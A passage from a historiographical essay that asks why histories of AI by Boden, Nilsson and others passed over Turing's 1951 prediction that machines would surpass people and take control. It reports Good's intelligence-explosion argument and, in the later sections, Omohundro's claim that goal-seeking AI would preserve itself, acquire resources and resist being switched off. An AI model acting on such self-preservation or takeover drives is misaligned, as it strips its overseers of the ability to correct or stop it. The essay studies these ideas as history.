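Connectionism is the attempt to get intelligence from networks of simple connected units, and Turing described such networks in the 1948 report. Boden therefore very probably knew both texts that contain his milder statements, including the objection about rivals in intellectual power. The two takeover passages date from about 1951, between the last two works in the table. She could follow Turing's career through these years without them, because the 1950 paper already contained his case for thinking machines and the 1952 paper was on a different subject.

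Boden places Turing's 1950 paper in her chapter on the philosophy of mind, nearly 1,200 pages after she introduces him. She treats it first as a sketch of a future AI, then as a challenge that philosophers dismissed, and last as the source of the Turing test. She thus presents the paper as a research plan and as a provocation to people who denied that machines could think, and neither role leads naturally to the question of what happens if the research succeeds.

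Boden's main interest was also a different one, the mind-body problem. Müller quotes her view that much of the attraction of cognitive science is its promise to help solve this problem, "one of the greatest philosophical puzzles of all". An author who hopes to solve it will want to know whether a mind could be a kind of machine. Turing's argument from universality bears directly on that question, but his prediction does not, since machines might take control whether or not they had minds in the philosopher's sense.

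Boden's history has places where danger could come up. Chapter 11, "Of Bombs and Bombshells", opens with about fifteen pages on AI and the military, including researchers' qualms about Star Wars, the American missile defence plan of the 1980s. The danger there comes from what governments do with computers, as in much of the criticism that AI researchers were used to hearing. Chapter 17, "What Next?", is about the future, but it covers all of cognitive science in only about nine pages.

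Boden also seems to have said little about machines surpassing people in general. In a later short introduction to AI, she told readers that her big history covered every topic in that book at greater length, except deep learning and the Singularity. She may still have mentioned Turing's prediction in passing, but a discussion of the Singularity would have been the most obvious place for it.

The headings are still weak evidence. Müller complained that some of them hide what the sections are about, citing the chapter on connectionism, where "Lighting the Fuse" and "Lamps Invisible" come before anything that reveals the subject. He also enjoyed the book's many anecdotes and asides, and one of these could easily include a sentence about machines taking control. Boden had warned readers that the book was one person's view of the field, not an encyclopedia.

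Any entries for Butler and Good would be in the name index, which starts on page 1613, but they would show little about whether Boden discussed machines taking control. Butler might appear for his ideas about life and mechanism, which would suit Boden's chapters on artificial life better than his joke about machines enslaving us. Good might appear as a member of the Ratio Club, a dining club for British scientists interested in brains and machines. Turing was also a member, and Boden has a section on the club's influence. The list of references, which starts on page 1453, would be more informative. If it includes *The Essential Turing* or the 1999 edition, Boden had access to the prediction and decided whether and how to use it.

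### What Nilsson took from each text

Nilsson recommends Boden's book in his notes as a "thorough history" of cognitive science. He also praises Pamela McCorduck's chapter on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and cites Martin Davis's history of the computer. He therefore knew several earlier histories and could have learned of Turing's prediction from any that mentioned it.

Nilsson was an engineer who joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1961 and worked there on Shakey, an early mobile robot, before becoming a professor at Stanford. He says in his preface that he had worked on AI for his whole career and that an "insider" should try to tell its story. He wrote partly for general readers and promised them no complicated mathematics.

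His notes show which of Turing's works he used. Three of them contain remarks about machines replacing or rivalling people.

| Turing's text | What Nilsson takes from it | What Turing also says there |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 paper | The universal machine | Nothing about intelligent machines |
| 1947 lecture in London | One machine can do the work of all; an early discussion of human-level intelligence | Computers will take over the work of the "masters" who program them |
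| 1948 report | Programming one machine replaces building many | People dislike the idea of rivals in intellectual power |
| 1950 paper | The imitation game, the objections and the child machine | We like to think man is in no danger of losing his commanding position |

The notes to Nilsson's main discussion of Turing include neither takeover passage. For the 1947 lecture, he cites two collections of Turing's papers, one from 1986 and the 1992 volume that left out the BBC talk. For the 1948 report, he cites the 1969 printing and directs readers to a facsimile in Copeland's online archive. He does not cite Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, however, and his index has no entry for Copeland. For Turing's life and thought, he relies on Andrew Hodges, quoting Hodges's short 1997 book and recommending his web pages.

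Nilsson may never have seen the prediction. He used older editions of texts he had probably known for decades, and they contained no sign that Turing had gone further in 1951. That would be a better excuse than Jones or Hodges had, since both had read the BBC script. It would still be a fairly weak one for a historian writing in 2009, when the lecture had been in print for fifty years and the paperback for five.

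Nilsson quotes Hodges as saying that, for Turing, sufficiently complex machines could evolve into behaviour "that had never been explicitly programmed". Nilsson uses this to explain why Turing thought computers could be creative, but it could equally explain why people might have trouble controlling them. Jones had also passed over this connection in the BBC talk.

### The objection that Turing "dealt with"

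Nilsson calls the 1950 paper the first modern article on the possibility of mechanizing all of human-style intelligence, and gives it about three and a half pages. He picks out three features that made it important.

The first is the imitation game. Nilsson quotes Turing's description at length, observes that most later versions simplify it, and mentions the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, which offered $100,000 for the first computer whose answers nobody could tell from a person's. He then casts some doubt on the test. People had allegedly mistaken Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA for a human, but in an exchange Nilsson prints, the program soon fails to follow the conversation. A machine might therefore pass a loose version of the test without being intelligent.

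The third feature is Turing's proposal to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Nilsson considers this the source of a strategy in AI and returns to it near the end of the book.

Between these two he lists the nine objections that Turing considered, quoting or summarising each. He gives the second, "Heads in the Sand", in Turing's words. He then says that Turing "nicely" handles all nine, except possibly the one about extrasensory perception, and leaves readers to look up the replies.

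Nilsson's brief treatment of the objections is reasonable in a book of some seven hundred pages, and it doesn't misrepresent most of them. Turing had real replies to the mathematical objection and to Lady Lovelace's. But he dismissed the second objection on his list, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, as not worth refuting, and he never said that the fear was groundless.

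A reader who has only Nilsson's list will probably think that Turing answered the fear itself. Nilsson strengthens this impression more than three hundred pages later, in a chapter on AI's setbacks and critics. He opens it by saying that AI has had naysayers since its earliest days and that Turing "anticipated (and dealt with)" some of their objections in 1950. He then promises to cover other controversies, including some that Turing did not foresee.

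Some of these arguments really were new, such as Dreyfus's that expertise depends on having a body and living in the world, but others were not. In a section called "But Should We?", Nilsson describes people who thought that AI ought not to do certain things, even if it could. After Weizenbaum, he discusses Lewis Thomas, a physician and essayist who, he says, recoiled from the prospect of machines "taking over".

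Thomas had written in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that artificial intelligence was the most depressing of all ideas about the future of the human species. He described the ambition to build computers smarter than people, which would then "take over and run the place", at first perhaps for human benefit and later for their own. He called this wrong and maybe evil, and said that if he thought it was coming he would spend all his days in protest.

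Turing and Thomas both thought the machines would take control if they were built. Thomas apparently did not believe that such machines were inevitable, and the idea horrified him. Turing thought they were quite possible and recommended the research. Nilsson presents the idea of machines taking over as a complaint from outside the field, in a chapter that opens by saying Turing had dealt with such critics. He could have used Turing here to show that a person might accept Thomas's forecast without sharing his disgust.

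Nilsson had little sympathy for the complaint. He thought the real danger lay in using machines before they were competent to do the work. Turing's worry was nearly the opposite, that machines would be too competent. A few pages later Nilsson lists the critics' words, including "obscenity", "evil" and "hideous", and rejects them all. He says that building something that matched the abilities of the human brain would be a tremendous scientific achievement and "well worth the risk", but he doesn't say there what he thinks the risk is.

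### Good's argument of 1965

Nilsson takes machines that surpass people more seriously in his last chapter. He begins with human-level AI, meaning machines that can do most of what people need intelligence to do, and he credits Turing generously. He reports John McCarthy's view that the first scientific discussion of human-level AI was apparently Turing's London lecture of 20 February 1947, and adds that Turing made it an explicit goal in 1950. When Nilsson moves on to superhuman intelligence, the first person he quotes is Good.

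Good, an English statistician, made the argument in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and presumably better than itself. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good said the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

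Most of the argument follows from the definition. If a machine is better than people at everything intellectual, it must be better than people at designing machines. Good called the next step, to an explosion, unquestionable, but it is less secure because it depends on how large each improvement is. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, after 25 generations the newest machine is more than ten times as good as the first. But if improvements get harder to find and the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines level off about 21 per cent above the first one.

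Turing had relied instead on machines that never die and that learn from one another. Such machines could keep improving even if none ever designed another. Good's argument explains much better why progress might be sudden. Turing barely developed his own argument, but it depends less on one particular skill.

Good and Turing also treat control differently. Good mentions it in a proviso, as something people would need to secure, perhaps with the machine's help, and he leaves open whether they would succeed. Turing says that we should expect to lose control. Neither explains how a machine would take it.

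### How the credit passes from Turing to Good

Nilsson writes that "some people have pointed out" that human-level AI necessarily implies superhuman intelligence, and he cites Good in support. Turing had said much the same in the '51 Society lecture, well before Good, although Good deserves the credit for the more complex idea of an intelligence explosion.

Nilsson introduces the passage with "Back in 1965", which makes that year sound like the beginning of the story, though he does not claim that Good was the first. He describes Good in brackets as a "co-worker of Alan Turing". Turing's own prediction belongs in that sentence, but Nilsson names him only to identify Good.

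Nilsson's chapter wrongly suggests that Turing imagined only machines as clever as people, and that his colleague went on to imagine cleverer ones. Nilsson uses the words "human level" to define Turing's place in the chapter. The division would convince anyone who knew only Turing's 1950 paper, because the imitation game goes no further than human performance. Yorick Wilks, whose work on conversational companions Nilsson describes a few pages earlier, avoided this mistake in a 2019 lecture by naming both men.

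Nilsson next quotes Jacob Schwartz, whose view is even closer to Turing's. Schwartz was a mathematician who doubted much of what AI researchers promised and had cancelled one of Nilsson's projects while directing a military research office. He wrote in 1987 that if artificial intelligences could be created at all, there was little reason to doubt that early successes could lead swiftly to superintelligences. These would explore possibilities, make plans and act on them far faster than people. He expected a new economics, a new sociology and a new history to follow.

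Like Turing, Schwartz first supposed that thinking machines were possible and then said that they would quickly surpass us. Neither relied on machines redesigning themselves. Nilsson could have illustrated the point just as well with Turing's much earlier lecture.

After Schwartz, Nilsson discusses Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who predicted a computer superintelligence by 2030, and Ray Kurzweil, who put the Singularity in 2045. Nilsson finds some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" and says that the idea of a singularity has provoked much derision, but he leaves readers to judge. As a sample, he gives Kurzweil's prediction that by 2045 machines will be improving themselves in runaway cycles, and technological progress will be explosive and "under the control of the machines".

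This is the closest anyone in Nilsson's chapter comes to Turing's words about machines taking control, and readers see it as an example of Kurzweil at his boldest. They might have found it less outlandish if they had known that Turing said something similar to a Manchester discussion group more than fifty years earlier. It would also have been harder for them to treat the idea as a recent enthusiasm of futurists.

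### The consequences, without Turing

Nilsson returns to Turing three pages after discussing Good, when he asks how researchers might achieve human-level AI and suggests proceeding in stages. He again quotes Turing on the child machine, and connects the idea with Marvin Minsky's advice to give a learning system a graded series of problems. He also quotes a list of goals by the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Once machines had these abilities, Nilsson says, researchers could educate them as Turing had proposed.

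After describing how AI might succeed, Nilsson discusses what might happen afterwards, again without mentioning Turing. Turing's '51 Society lecture would have suited this part of the chapter especially well, because it goes on from educating a machine to the consequences of success, whereas his 1950 paper ends with the education.

Nilsson expects human-level AI sometime in the twenty-first century, and he asks whether we will have built a social order by then that prevents superintelligent machines from "fighting us and each other". He also asks whether we can even define what it would mean for them to serve only acceptable goals. Turing did not ask either question so directly.

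He answers partly with more from Schwartz, who mainly feared what people would do with the machines. Dictators or small oligarchies might rule through robot armies that needed few human soldiers. Society might sink into pleasure-seeking once nobody had a reason to work. Schwartz also feared that humans would lose what remained of their sense of being unique and come to see themselves as "little more than a primitive animal". In the BBC talk, Turing had expected the same injury to our pride.

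The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro supplied a step missing from Turing's argument. He said that AI systems will be designed to have goals and will pursue them as effectively as they can. To do so, they will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals are. This helps explain why a machine that is merely cleverer than people might come into conflict with them. It also casts doubt on turning off the power, a remedy Turing mentioned but did not trust, because a machine with a task to finish has a reason to stay switched on.

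Nilsson says that these drives remind us of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew of its spaceship. He nevertheless thinks Omohundro's concerns are valid. He doubts the solution, which was to build human values into the machines from the start. People would first have to agree on those values, he says, and their disagreements about values often lead to wars.

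Nilsson discussed HAL and Omohundro in one paragraph, and he even complained that some of his colleagues had become so anxious for respectability that they avoided the goal of human-level AI. He therefore does not seem to have left out Turing's prediction because he found the topic embarrassing or beneath him, though insider historians may have had other motives.

Nilsson ends the chapter with work and wages. He observes that society already depends on technologies that fewer and fewer people understand, then cites the economist Robin Hanson, who compared the tasks machines do best to a rising sea. As machines become cheaper and smarter, the water covers more of the land where people can earn a living. Hanson thought it might eventually cover everything, but that a small share of the wealth the machines produced would let people live comfortably. Nilsson calls this an optimistic note to end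 on. Turing also mentioned lost jobs, in the paragraph of his lecture that leads up to the takeover prediction.

### Checking the rest of Nilsson's book

Nilsson's index lists eleven pages under Turing's name. He discusses the universal machine, the 1950 paper, the early objections, human-level AI or the child machine on nine of them, without mentioning either takeover passage. The prediction isn't needed on the other two, which are page 123, where he begins his account of game-playing programs, and page 158, where the entry concerns Bletchley Park.

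The index is incomplete, since it omits page 647, where Nilsson calls Good a co-worker of Turing's. But Nilsson doesn't mention Turing's prediction there, in the discussion of superintelligence, or in the later pages on its consequences. He also doesn't mention it in the section where Thomas worries about machines taking over. The most likely place left is the opening chapter on old dreams of artificial beings, which includes a picture from the play *R.U.R.* and could have covered *Erewhon*, but the index has no entry for its author, Samuel Butler.

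This makes it very probable that Nilsson omits the prediction altogether rather than softening it, and searching the web version for "Erewhon" and "take control" would remove most of the remaining doubt. He discusses fear of intelligent machines in four places, where he reports the views of Turing's imagined objectors in 1950, of critics such as Thomas, of Good and the futurists, and of Schwartz and Omohundro. Turing is quoted only in the first, where he is stating the view of people he disagrees with.

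## Why the prediction was neglected: the explanations compared

Historians may have passed over Turing's prediction because they never saw it, took it for a joke, or had other things to write about. For each of fourteen works, the table shows which of Turing's texts the author used, whether they quoted or reported the takeover passages, whom they credited with the idea of machines taking over, and whether they softened Turing's remarks. "Unknown" marks a point that only a book's full text or index can settle.

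| Work | Turing's texts used | Takeover passages | Machine takeover credited to | Softened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys by Goldstine (1972), Campbell-Kelly and Aspray (1996), Ceruzzi (1998) and Davis (2000) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| McCorduck (1979, second edition 2004) | Probably the 1950 paper | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hodges (1983) | 1950 paper, BBC talk and others | BBC passage apparently left out; lecture unknown | Trethowan, who cited Butler | Unknown |
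| Crevier (1993) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dyson (1997) | Probably the 1950 paper | Unknown | Butler; Turing unknown | Unknown |
| Agar (2003) | 1947 lecture | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jones (2004) | BBC talk, 1936 and 1950 papers | Neither | Nobody | No, omitted |
| Copeland (1999 and 2004) | All four | Both, in full | Turing | Yes, as "hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff" |
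| Boden (2006) | Probably the 1948 report and 1950 paper | Probably neither | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hodges (2008) | 1950 paper and BBC talk | Neither | Nobody | No, omitted |
| Nilsson (2010) | 1936 and 1950 papers, 1947 lecture, 1948 report | Almost certainly neither | Good, then Schwartz, Vinge and Kurzweil | No, omitted |

Only four of the fourteen works give a reasonably firm answer. Copeland printed both passages but softened the prediction. Jones omitted it, as did Hodges in his 2008 chapter and, almost certainly, Nilsson. None of the four treated it as a forecast readers might want to weigh. Copeland credited Turing, Nilsson credited I. J. Good, and the other two credited nobody.

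These four works are an odd sample, made up of one full-length history (Nilsson's), an article, a chapter and an edition. All four date from 1999 or later, so the evidence is thinnest for the earlier decades, when the passages were hardest to find. The evidence still counts against some of the explanations.

### Were the texts too hard to find?

If historians neglected the prediction because its sources were hard to find, we would expect them to have started mentioning it after a journal reprinted the '51 Society lecture in 1996, and to have mentioned it more often after Copeland's editions of 1999 and 2004. We would also expect those who didn't mention it to have used only the older texts, which were easier to find.

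The table shows that access to Turing's words was not enough to make writers discuss the prediction. Jones worked from the BBC's own transcript of the talk, and Hodges cited the edition that contains both passages, but both wrote about something else. The table can't show whether mentions rose, because nobody can measure a rise without knowing what the earlier books contain.

Nilsson fits the scarcity explanation better, because he relied on older collections that held neither passage. Those collections were easy to miss. In a review of Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, the logician John Dawson thought many people had probably never noticed Turing's collected works. The four volumes have different titles and editors, and three came out in 1992 but the last only in 2001.

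Two remarks by AI researchers also fit this explanation. In 1995, before any of the reprints, Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, called AI the proud heir of Boole, Babbage and Turing, "but not of Mary Shelley". In 2007, after all the reprints, Drew McDermott wrote that Turing was his own Mary Shelley. One would expect this change once the 1951 texts were in circulation. But the remarks come from only three people, and we can't tell from McDermott's remark whether he had read those texts or had only thought about the 1950 paper.

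McCorduck's two editions would make a better test, because the same author published before and after the reprints. If the prediction is missing from the 1979 text but appears in the 2004 afterword, scarcity probably mattered. If it is missing from both, she either hadn't looked or didn't think it important, and the reprints made no difference. For now, scarcity is a plausible explanation for the neglect in books written before 1996, but it is a weak one for most later books.

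### The 1950 paper and its test

Turing's paper in *Mind* was in print long before his '51 Society lecture. According to The New Atlantis, the paper was only six years old when it appeared in *The World of Mathematics* (1956), an anthology of classic writings, most of them by the greatest mathematicians and logicians. The editor, James Newman, changed the title to "Can a Machine Think?" without telling readers. The lecture was first printed three years later, in a memoir by Turing's mother, Sara. By then the general public could already associate Turing with the question of whether machines can think, rather than with what would happen after they did.

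The name of the imitation game changed as well. In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, the philosopher Blay Whitby observes that commentators soon began calling it the Turing test instead of a game. He thinks this encouraged people to read the paper as an operational definition of intelligence, one that tells you how to check for it, which he argues Turing never intended. Whitby adds that Turing was always careful to call it a game, but Turing refers to "our test" in the 1950 paper and used the word "test" again in the radio discussion of January 1952.

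Hayes and Ford show how completely the test could come to stand for Turing. They gave their paper as invited speakers at a major AI conference, and they quoted a textbook of 1993 that defined AI as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass the test. They wanted the field to give this goal up. Their main objections concern the design of the experiment:

- The machine succeeds when the judge detects no difference. That might mean that the machine is intelligent, or that the judge asked poor questions.
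- The game can't measure partial progress. A player who gives himself away in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose.
- A machine would have to conceal any inhuman talents and think constantly about the impression it was making. Its designers would end up building "an artificial con artist".

Hayes and Ford compared building AI by imitating humans to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Engineers made progress with flight once they stopped copying birds and worked separately on problems such as lift and control. Hayes and Ford believed AI researchers should approach thought the same way.

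Hayes and Ford's last objection was that Turing's vision might be "too restrictive", because he had chosen human intelligence as the goal. They connected the hope of a superhuman machine with John McCarthy, Edward Feigenbaum and Marvin Minsky, and called it the "HAL vision of AI", after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yet Turing had said in the lecture that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip us. Hayes and Ford cite only his 1950 paper, and their complaint is reasonable if judged by that paper alone. Nilsson later divided the credit similarly, giving Turing human-level AI and Good everything beyond it.

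So both critics and defenders of the test could see Turing as someone who asked whether machines could equal us. Schaffer wrote that the "wealth of commentary" on Turing's proposals had dealt mainly with the imitation game. Hodges shows a milder form of the same emphasis on his website, *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. He says that the 1951 talk and lecture contain "further points of interest", but that Turing argued most fully and confidently in the 1950 paper that computers would acquire abilities "rivalling human intelligence". That may be true, but a reader has to turn to the 1951 talk and lecture for Turing's prediction that machines would surpass human intelligence.

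If the paper drew attention away from Turing's other texts, authors who had those texts should have used them mainly as commentary on it. All four authors in the firm cases did this. Jones compared Turing's use of "thinking" on the radio with his more careful use in *Mind*. Hodges described the talk as basically a version of the paper, and Copeland valued the newly published texts for what they reveal about the test. Nilsson built his account of Turing around the paper's three main features. No other explanation fits all four authors so well.

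Historians did look beyond Turing's 1950 paper when another text could answer their question. Agar and Schaffer both made good use of his 1947 lecture, and Boden seems to have gone to the 1948 report for his ideas about networks and to a 1952 paper for his biology. But historians seldom read Turing with the question of what would follow if AI succeeded. The Turing test probably helped to keep it that way, because people could hold contests, award prizes and dispute the rules, whereas for most of the twentieth century the prediction gave researchers nothing to try out.

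### Did readers think he was joking?

Some of Turing's contemporaries doubted that he was entirely serious. When he suggested in his 1949 interview with *The Times* that a machine might write sonnets, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* commented, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously" (quoted by Gonçalves).

The editorial is good evidence of a habit, but it came out about two years before the takeover passages and was about poetry. In the interview Turing had claimed that machines would compete with people on equal terms, a much weaker claim than that they would take control. Others took him very seriously that year. Jefferson thought his views dangerous, and Dom Illtyd Trethowan wanted responsible scientists to disown them. The philosopher Wolfe Mays also seems to have taken him seriously. He wrote a reply to the 1950 paper for the same issue of *Mind*, but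 later recalled that the editor, Gilbert Ryle, turned it down as "too polemical". In the reply, which came out in 1952, Mays complained of the "Frankenstein nature" of the machine mind.

In his review of the BBC talk in *The Listener*, Martin Armstrong objected to the word "thinks", which he believed Turing was misusing. Armstrong wrote humorously, and in the passage that Jones reprints, he imagines himself as a schoolboy who raises his hand every few minutes to ask Turing what he means. The review can therefore be mistaken for another case of amusement, but Armstrong doesn't suggest that Turing was joking.

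Armstrong had heard Turing ask where thinking machines would leave us, and he moved straight on to the meaning of "think". His review belongs with the evidence about the 1950 paper more than with the evidence about jokes, even though he was responding to the radio and not to *Mind*. The word itself was enough to draw him away from the danger. (Turing had tried to help. He told listeners that by "to think" he meant, roughly, to imitate a brain, but Jones points out that anyone hearing the talk once could easily have missed it.)

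The table offers little direct support for the explanation that authors thought Turing was joking. An author who thought so might have said it, which would count as softening, or might have left the prediction out. Omission also fits all the other explanations, so only softening can count in favour of this one. Copeland is the only clear case of softening, and he complained that the prediction was hackneyed, not that it was funny.

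The fullest statement of the idea that Turing was joking came later, in Proudfoot's *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), a short article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Proudfoot describes Turing's response to fears about AI as "gentle mockery" and sees him as following Samuel Butler, who in her view was ridiculing the opponents of machines. But she also finds "a serious edge" to Turing's humour, thinks he almost welcomed the prospect of a humbling lesson for the human race, and calls the end of the BBC talk chilling.

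Several of her examples depend on how she arranges the quotations. She quotes Turing's estimate from the BBC talk that the danger was "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and follows it directly with the sentence about machines taking control, which comes from the lecture. She presents his remark about the pig and the rat as a dry answer to newspapers that had protested at his interview in *The Times*, but he made it two years after that interview. She says he joked that we might be able to keep the machines subservient by turning off the power, but Turing's sentence begins "Even if we could", and his point is that we would feel humbled anyway.

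*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, goes further. It presents Turing as a voice of sanity who satirized both hopeful and fearful views of AI, and claims he signalled his irony about the pig and the rat by citing *Erewhon*. But he cited *Erewhon* in the lecture, not in the BBC talk, where he mentioned the pig and the rat. The essay also reports that he called the prospect of machines superseding us "remote" but omits the rest of the phrase, which in context makes the danger sound nearer.

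A reference to Butler wouldn't prove much anyway, since Turing had listed Butler's chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, in which he argued seriously. Interpreters also disagree about what Butler was mocking. Proudfoot sees ridicule of people who feared machines, while Gonçalves sees a satire on Darwin's theory of evolution.

Neither piece can have influenced a history written before 2010, but both show that people who know these texts well can still read them as mostly mockery. Some earlier historians may well have done the same.

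### What Gonçalves claims, and about whom

Gonçalves gives the most developed account of why people misread Turing. He argues that historians, philosophers and scientists have "largely caricatured or minimized" Turing's irony, and he traces this to images of Turing that go back to people who knew him. He thinks the images of Turing as a childlike joker and as a Frankenstein, both of which he finds in Hodges, have spread widely, while the image of him as a radical utopian, a scientific version of the poet Shelley, has hardly been explored.

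Gonçalves then argues that Turing's irony had a purpose. He draws on John V. Price's study of the philosopher David Hume, whose opinions about religion could have brought him persecution. According to Price, irony let Hume express those opinions to people who would have been shocked if he had stated them outright. Gonçalves believes Turing was in a similar position. He also quotes Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, who remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled" and that Turing insisted on complete intellectual honesty.

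According to Gonçalves, Turing aimed his satire at chauvinists of every kind, and above all at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to protect their power. Gonçalves begins with the 1947 lecture, in which Turing said that the "masters" who programmed a computer would resist being replaced. He finds the same people in Turing's work from 1948, where intellectuals "have more to lose" from a rival, and from 1951, where they fear for their jobs. Once machines could do intellectual work, that work would become merely mechanical, and the intellectuals would become ordinary people. Gonçalves adds that Turing imagined many separate machines, each taught by an individual and learning from its own experience, and that such machines could help spread power through society. He compares this vision to Shelley's play *Prometheus Unbound*, in which a tyrant falls without bloodshed.

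This is a persuasive answer to the claim that Turing was only joking. Someone can be ironic and still mean what he says, and the argument in the BBC passage doesn't depend on its humour. Turing argues there that machines may become more intelligent than people, that no known limit prevents this, and that if it happens at all, it will almost certainly be within a thousand years.

The political part is harder to find in the 1951 texts. In the talk, Turing said that we would feel humbled "as a species", which would be an odd way to describe a few professors losing their position. The lecture does mention intellectuals, but Turing thinks they are probably wrong about losing their jobs, and he writes of machines outstripping "our" powers. In his last sentence, the machines take control, not ordinary people. Gonçalves bases the idea that individuals would own and teach the machines partly on Max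 Newman's recollection that Turing pictured proud owners repeating the funny things "my machine" had said that morning. This recollection is weak evidence for a theory about the distribution of power.

Another limit of Gonçalves's thesis is that he hasn't tested it on the standard histories of AI. He says that most interpreters have caricatured Turing's vision or played it down, and he names Agar as an exception. But the writers he examines are mostly biographers, editors and critics, including Hodges, Copeland, Proudfoot, Mays, and Hayes and Ford. He also discusses a novel by Ian McEwan. He doesn't discuss McCorduck, Crevier, Boden or Nilsson, who wrote the standard histories.

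The claim also doesn't fit those histories especially well. An author has to address a remark to caricature it or play it down, and the most common result among the firm cases is that the author never mentions it. Gonçalves cites Jones's article for facts about the BBC series but doesn't mention that Jones left out the warning. His thesis works for Copeland and for Hodges's portrait of Turing as a Frankenstein. He would need a further argument to explain an author like Nilsson, who admired the 1950 paper, took superhuman machines seriously and apparently didn't know that Turing had predicted them.

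### Did insiders protect the field?

AI researchers had reasons to keep quiet about a founder who expected machines to take over, because critics had called their work impossible, fraudulent or wicked. McCorduck (2015), in *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, lists opinions she had heard, including that AI was a joke and that it would "bring on another Holocaust". A historian who sympathised with the researchers might not want to give such critics a quotation from Turing.

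But a motive isn't evidence that anyone acted on it. Direct evidence might be a draft from which an author had cut the passage, or a letter in which a colleague advised leaving it out. No such evidence has come to light. McCorduck's conversations with the pioneers for her book were recorded and typed up, so there is at least somewhere to look in her case. In her account of the book, reposted at *The Edge of Chaos*, she recalls that the field was then "young and generally unknown", and that the pioneers' explanations of their work were spontaneous and "often full of glorious fun". These don't sound like people guarding a secret, though she was describing them fondly and many years later.

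Hayes and Ford offer the closest example of AI insiders trying to shape Turing's legacy to protect the field's reputation. They say that defining AI by his test damages its public image. They cite a 1994 article in *The Atlantic* whose author called traditional AI "a backwater at best" because nobody had written a program that could converse convincingly on even one subject. They were embarrassed that AI appeared to be failing, whereas a prediction that machines would soon outstrip us would have been awkward because it implied that AI would succeed too well.

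They did play down the danger, in a footnote. They suggest that people worry about superhuman machines because they imagine such a machine would also have "superhuman political ambition" and be open to human temptations. They concede that building one like that might be unwise, but say that nothing requires it. This is a real argument, but it doesn't answer Turing, who never mentioned ambition and expected the machines to gain control because they would be cleverer. They also published it under their own names for an audience of colleagues, which people who want to hush up a worry don't usually do.

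The idea that insiders were protecting AI is, on present evidence, the weakest of the explanations, although it could still be true of individual authors. If it were right, outsiders should have been readier to report the prediction, but the table shows no such pattern. Jones wrote as a historian of computing and Hodges as a mathematician with doubts about AI, and both left it out. Nilsson, who had spent his whole career in the field, reported the warnings of Good, Omohundro and Lewis Thomas, so he had no visible reason to hide Turing's. McDermott, another insider, volunteered the comparison with Mary Shelley.

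### Histories of what people built

A more innocent explanation is that historians write about things that happened, and in 2009 nobody could say whether Turing's prediction would come true. A historian with decades of programs and robots to describe might reasonably leave the prediction to futurists.

Some general surveys of computing probably left out the prediction because it was outside their subject. Goldstine was writing about the machines that led to the modern computer, and Ceruzzi about the industry that followed, so neither needed to say what computers might do to humanity. If this were the main reason for the neglect, though, histories with a chapter on the future should include the prediction. Nilsson's doesn't, although its last chapter is full of other people's forecasts.

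McCorduck's book also does not fit the explanation that historians confined themselves to working programs. She says she conceived it as a history that begins with the dreams of the Greek poets "and the nightmares of the Hebrew prophets", and her last chapter ends by speculating about where AI might go. Crevier and Boden also looked ahead. Crevier forecast that computers would reach common-sense reasoning by about 2020, and Boden gave nine pages to what would come next.

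Historians were also willing to report Turing's own forecasts. One of the best known is that an interrogator in the imitation game would make the right identification no more than 70 per cent of the time. Hayes and Ford repeated this forecast but reversed it, saying the machine should succeed 70 per cent of the time. Jones quoted the forecast about typed questions and answers but left out the danger Turing mentioned in the same talk. Copeland's section "Turing's Predictions" covered his predictions about the imitation game. These historians chose Turing's forecasts about the test over his others.

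A narrower version of this explanation holds up better. Most of these books are roughly chronological, so Turing belongs near the beginning and the future at the end, where the author turns to living people. McCorduck, for example, puts Turing in chapter 3 and the future in chapter 14. But chapter order can't have been decisive for Nilsson, who returned to the 1950 paper in his last chapter, more than six hundred pages later, to discuss educating a child machine. He could have brought in the lecture there too, if he had known it or thought of it.

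### How much is hindsight?

Turing gave the prediction little space, so it is easy to exaggerate what the historians missed. The BBC passage, from the question of where we should be to the remark about anxiety, is about 160 words long and would have taken him little more than a minute to read aloud, in a talk of about twenty minutes. The last paragraph of the lecture is about 180 words long, and nearly half of it is about religious opposition and intellectuals who fear for their jobs. Both passages are conditional, and he never developed either one. Judging by the space Turing gave them, a historian who read them in 1983 could fairly have thought them less important than his argument about universality.

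If neglect is partly an illusion of hindsight, attention to the passages should follow public worry about AI more closely than it follows when the passages became available. The later commentary fits this well. Both passages had been in print since 1999, but most of the people who argued about them at length did so after the worry had grown. Proudfoot was responding in 2015 to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The Oxford University Press essay begins with a film about killer drones that had gone viral a few weeks earlier, and Gonçalves wrote in 2023, when ChatGPT was in the news.

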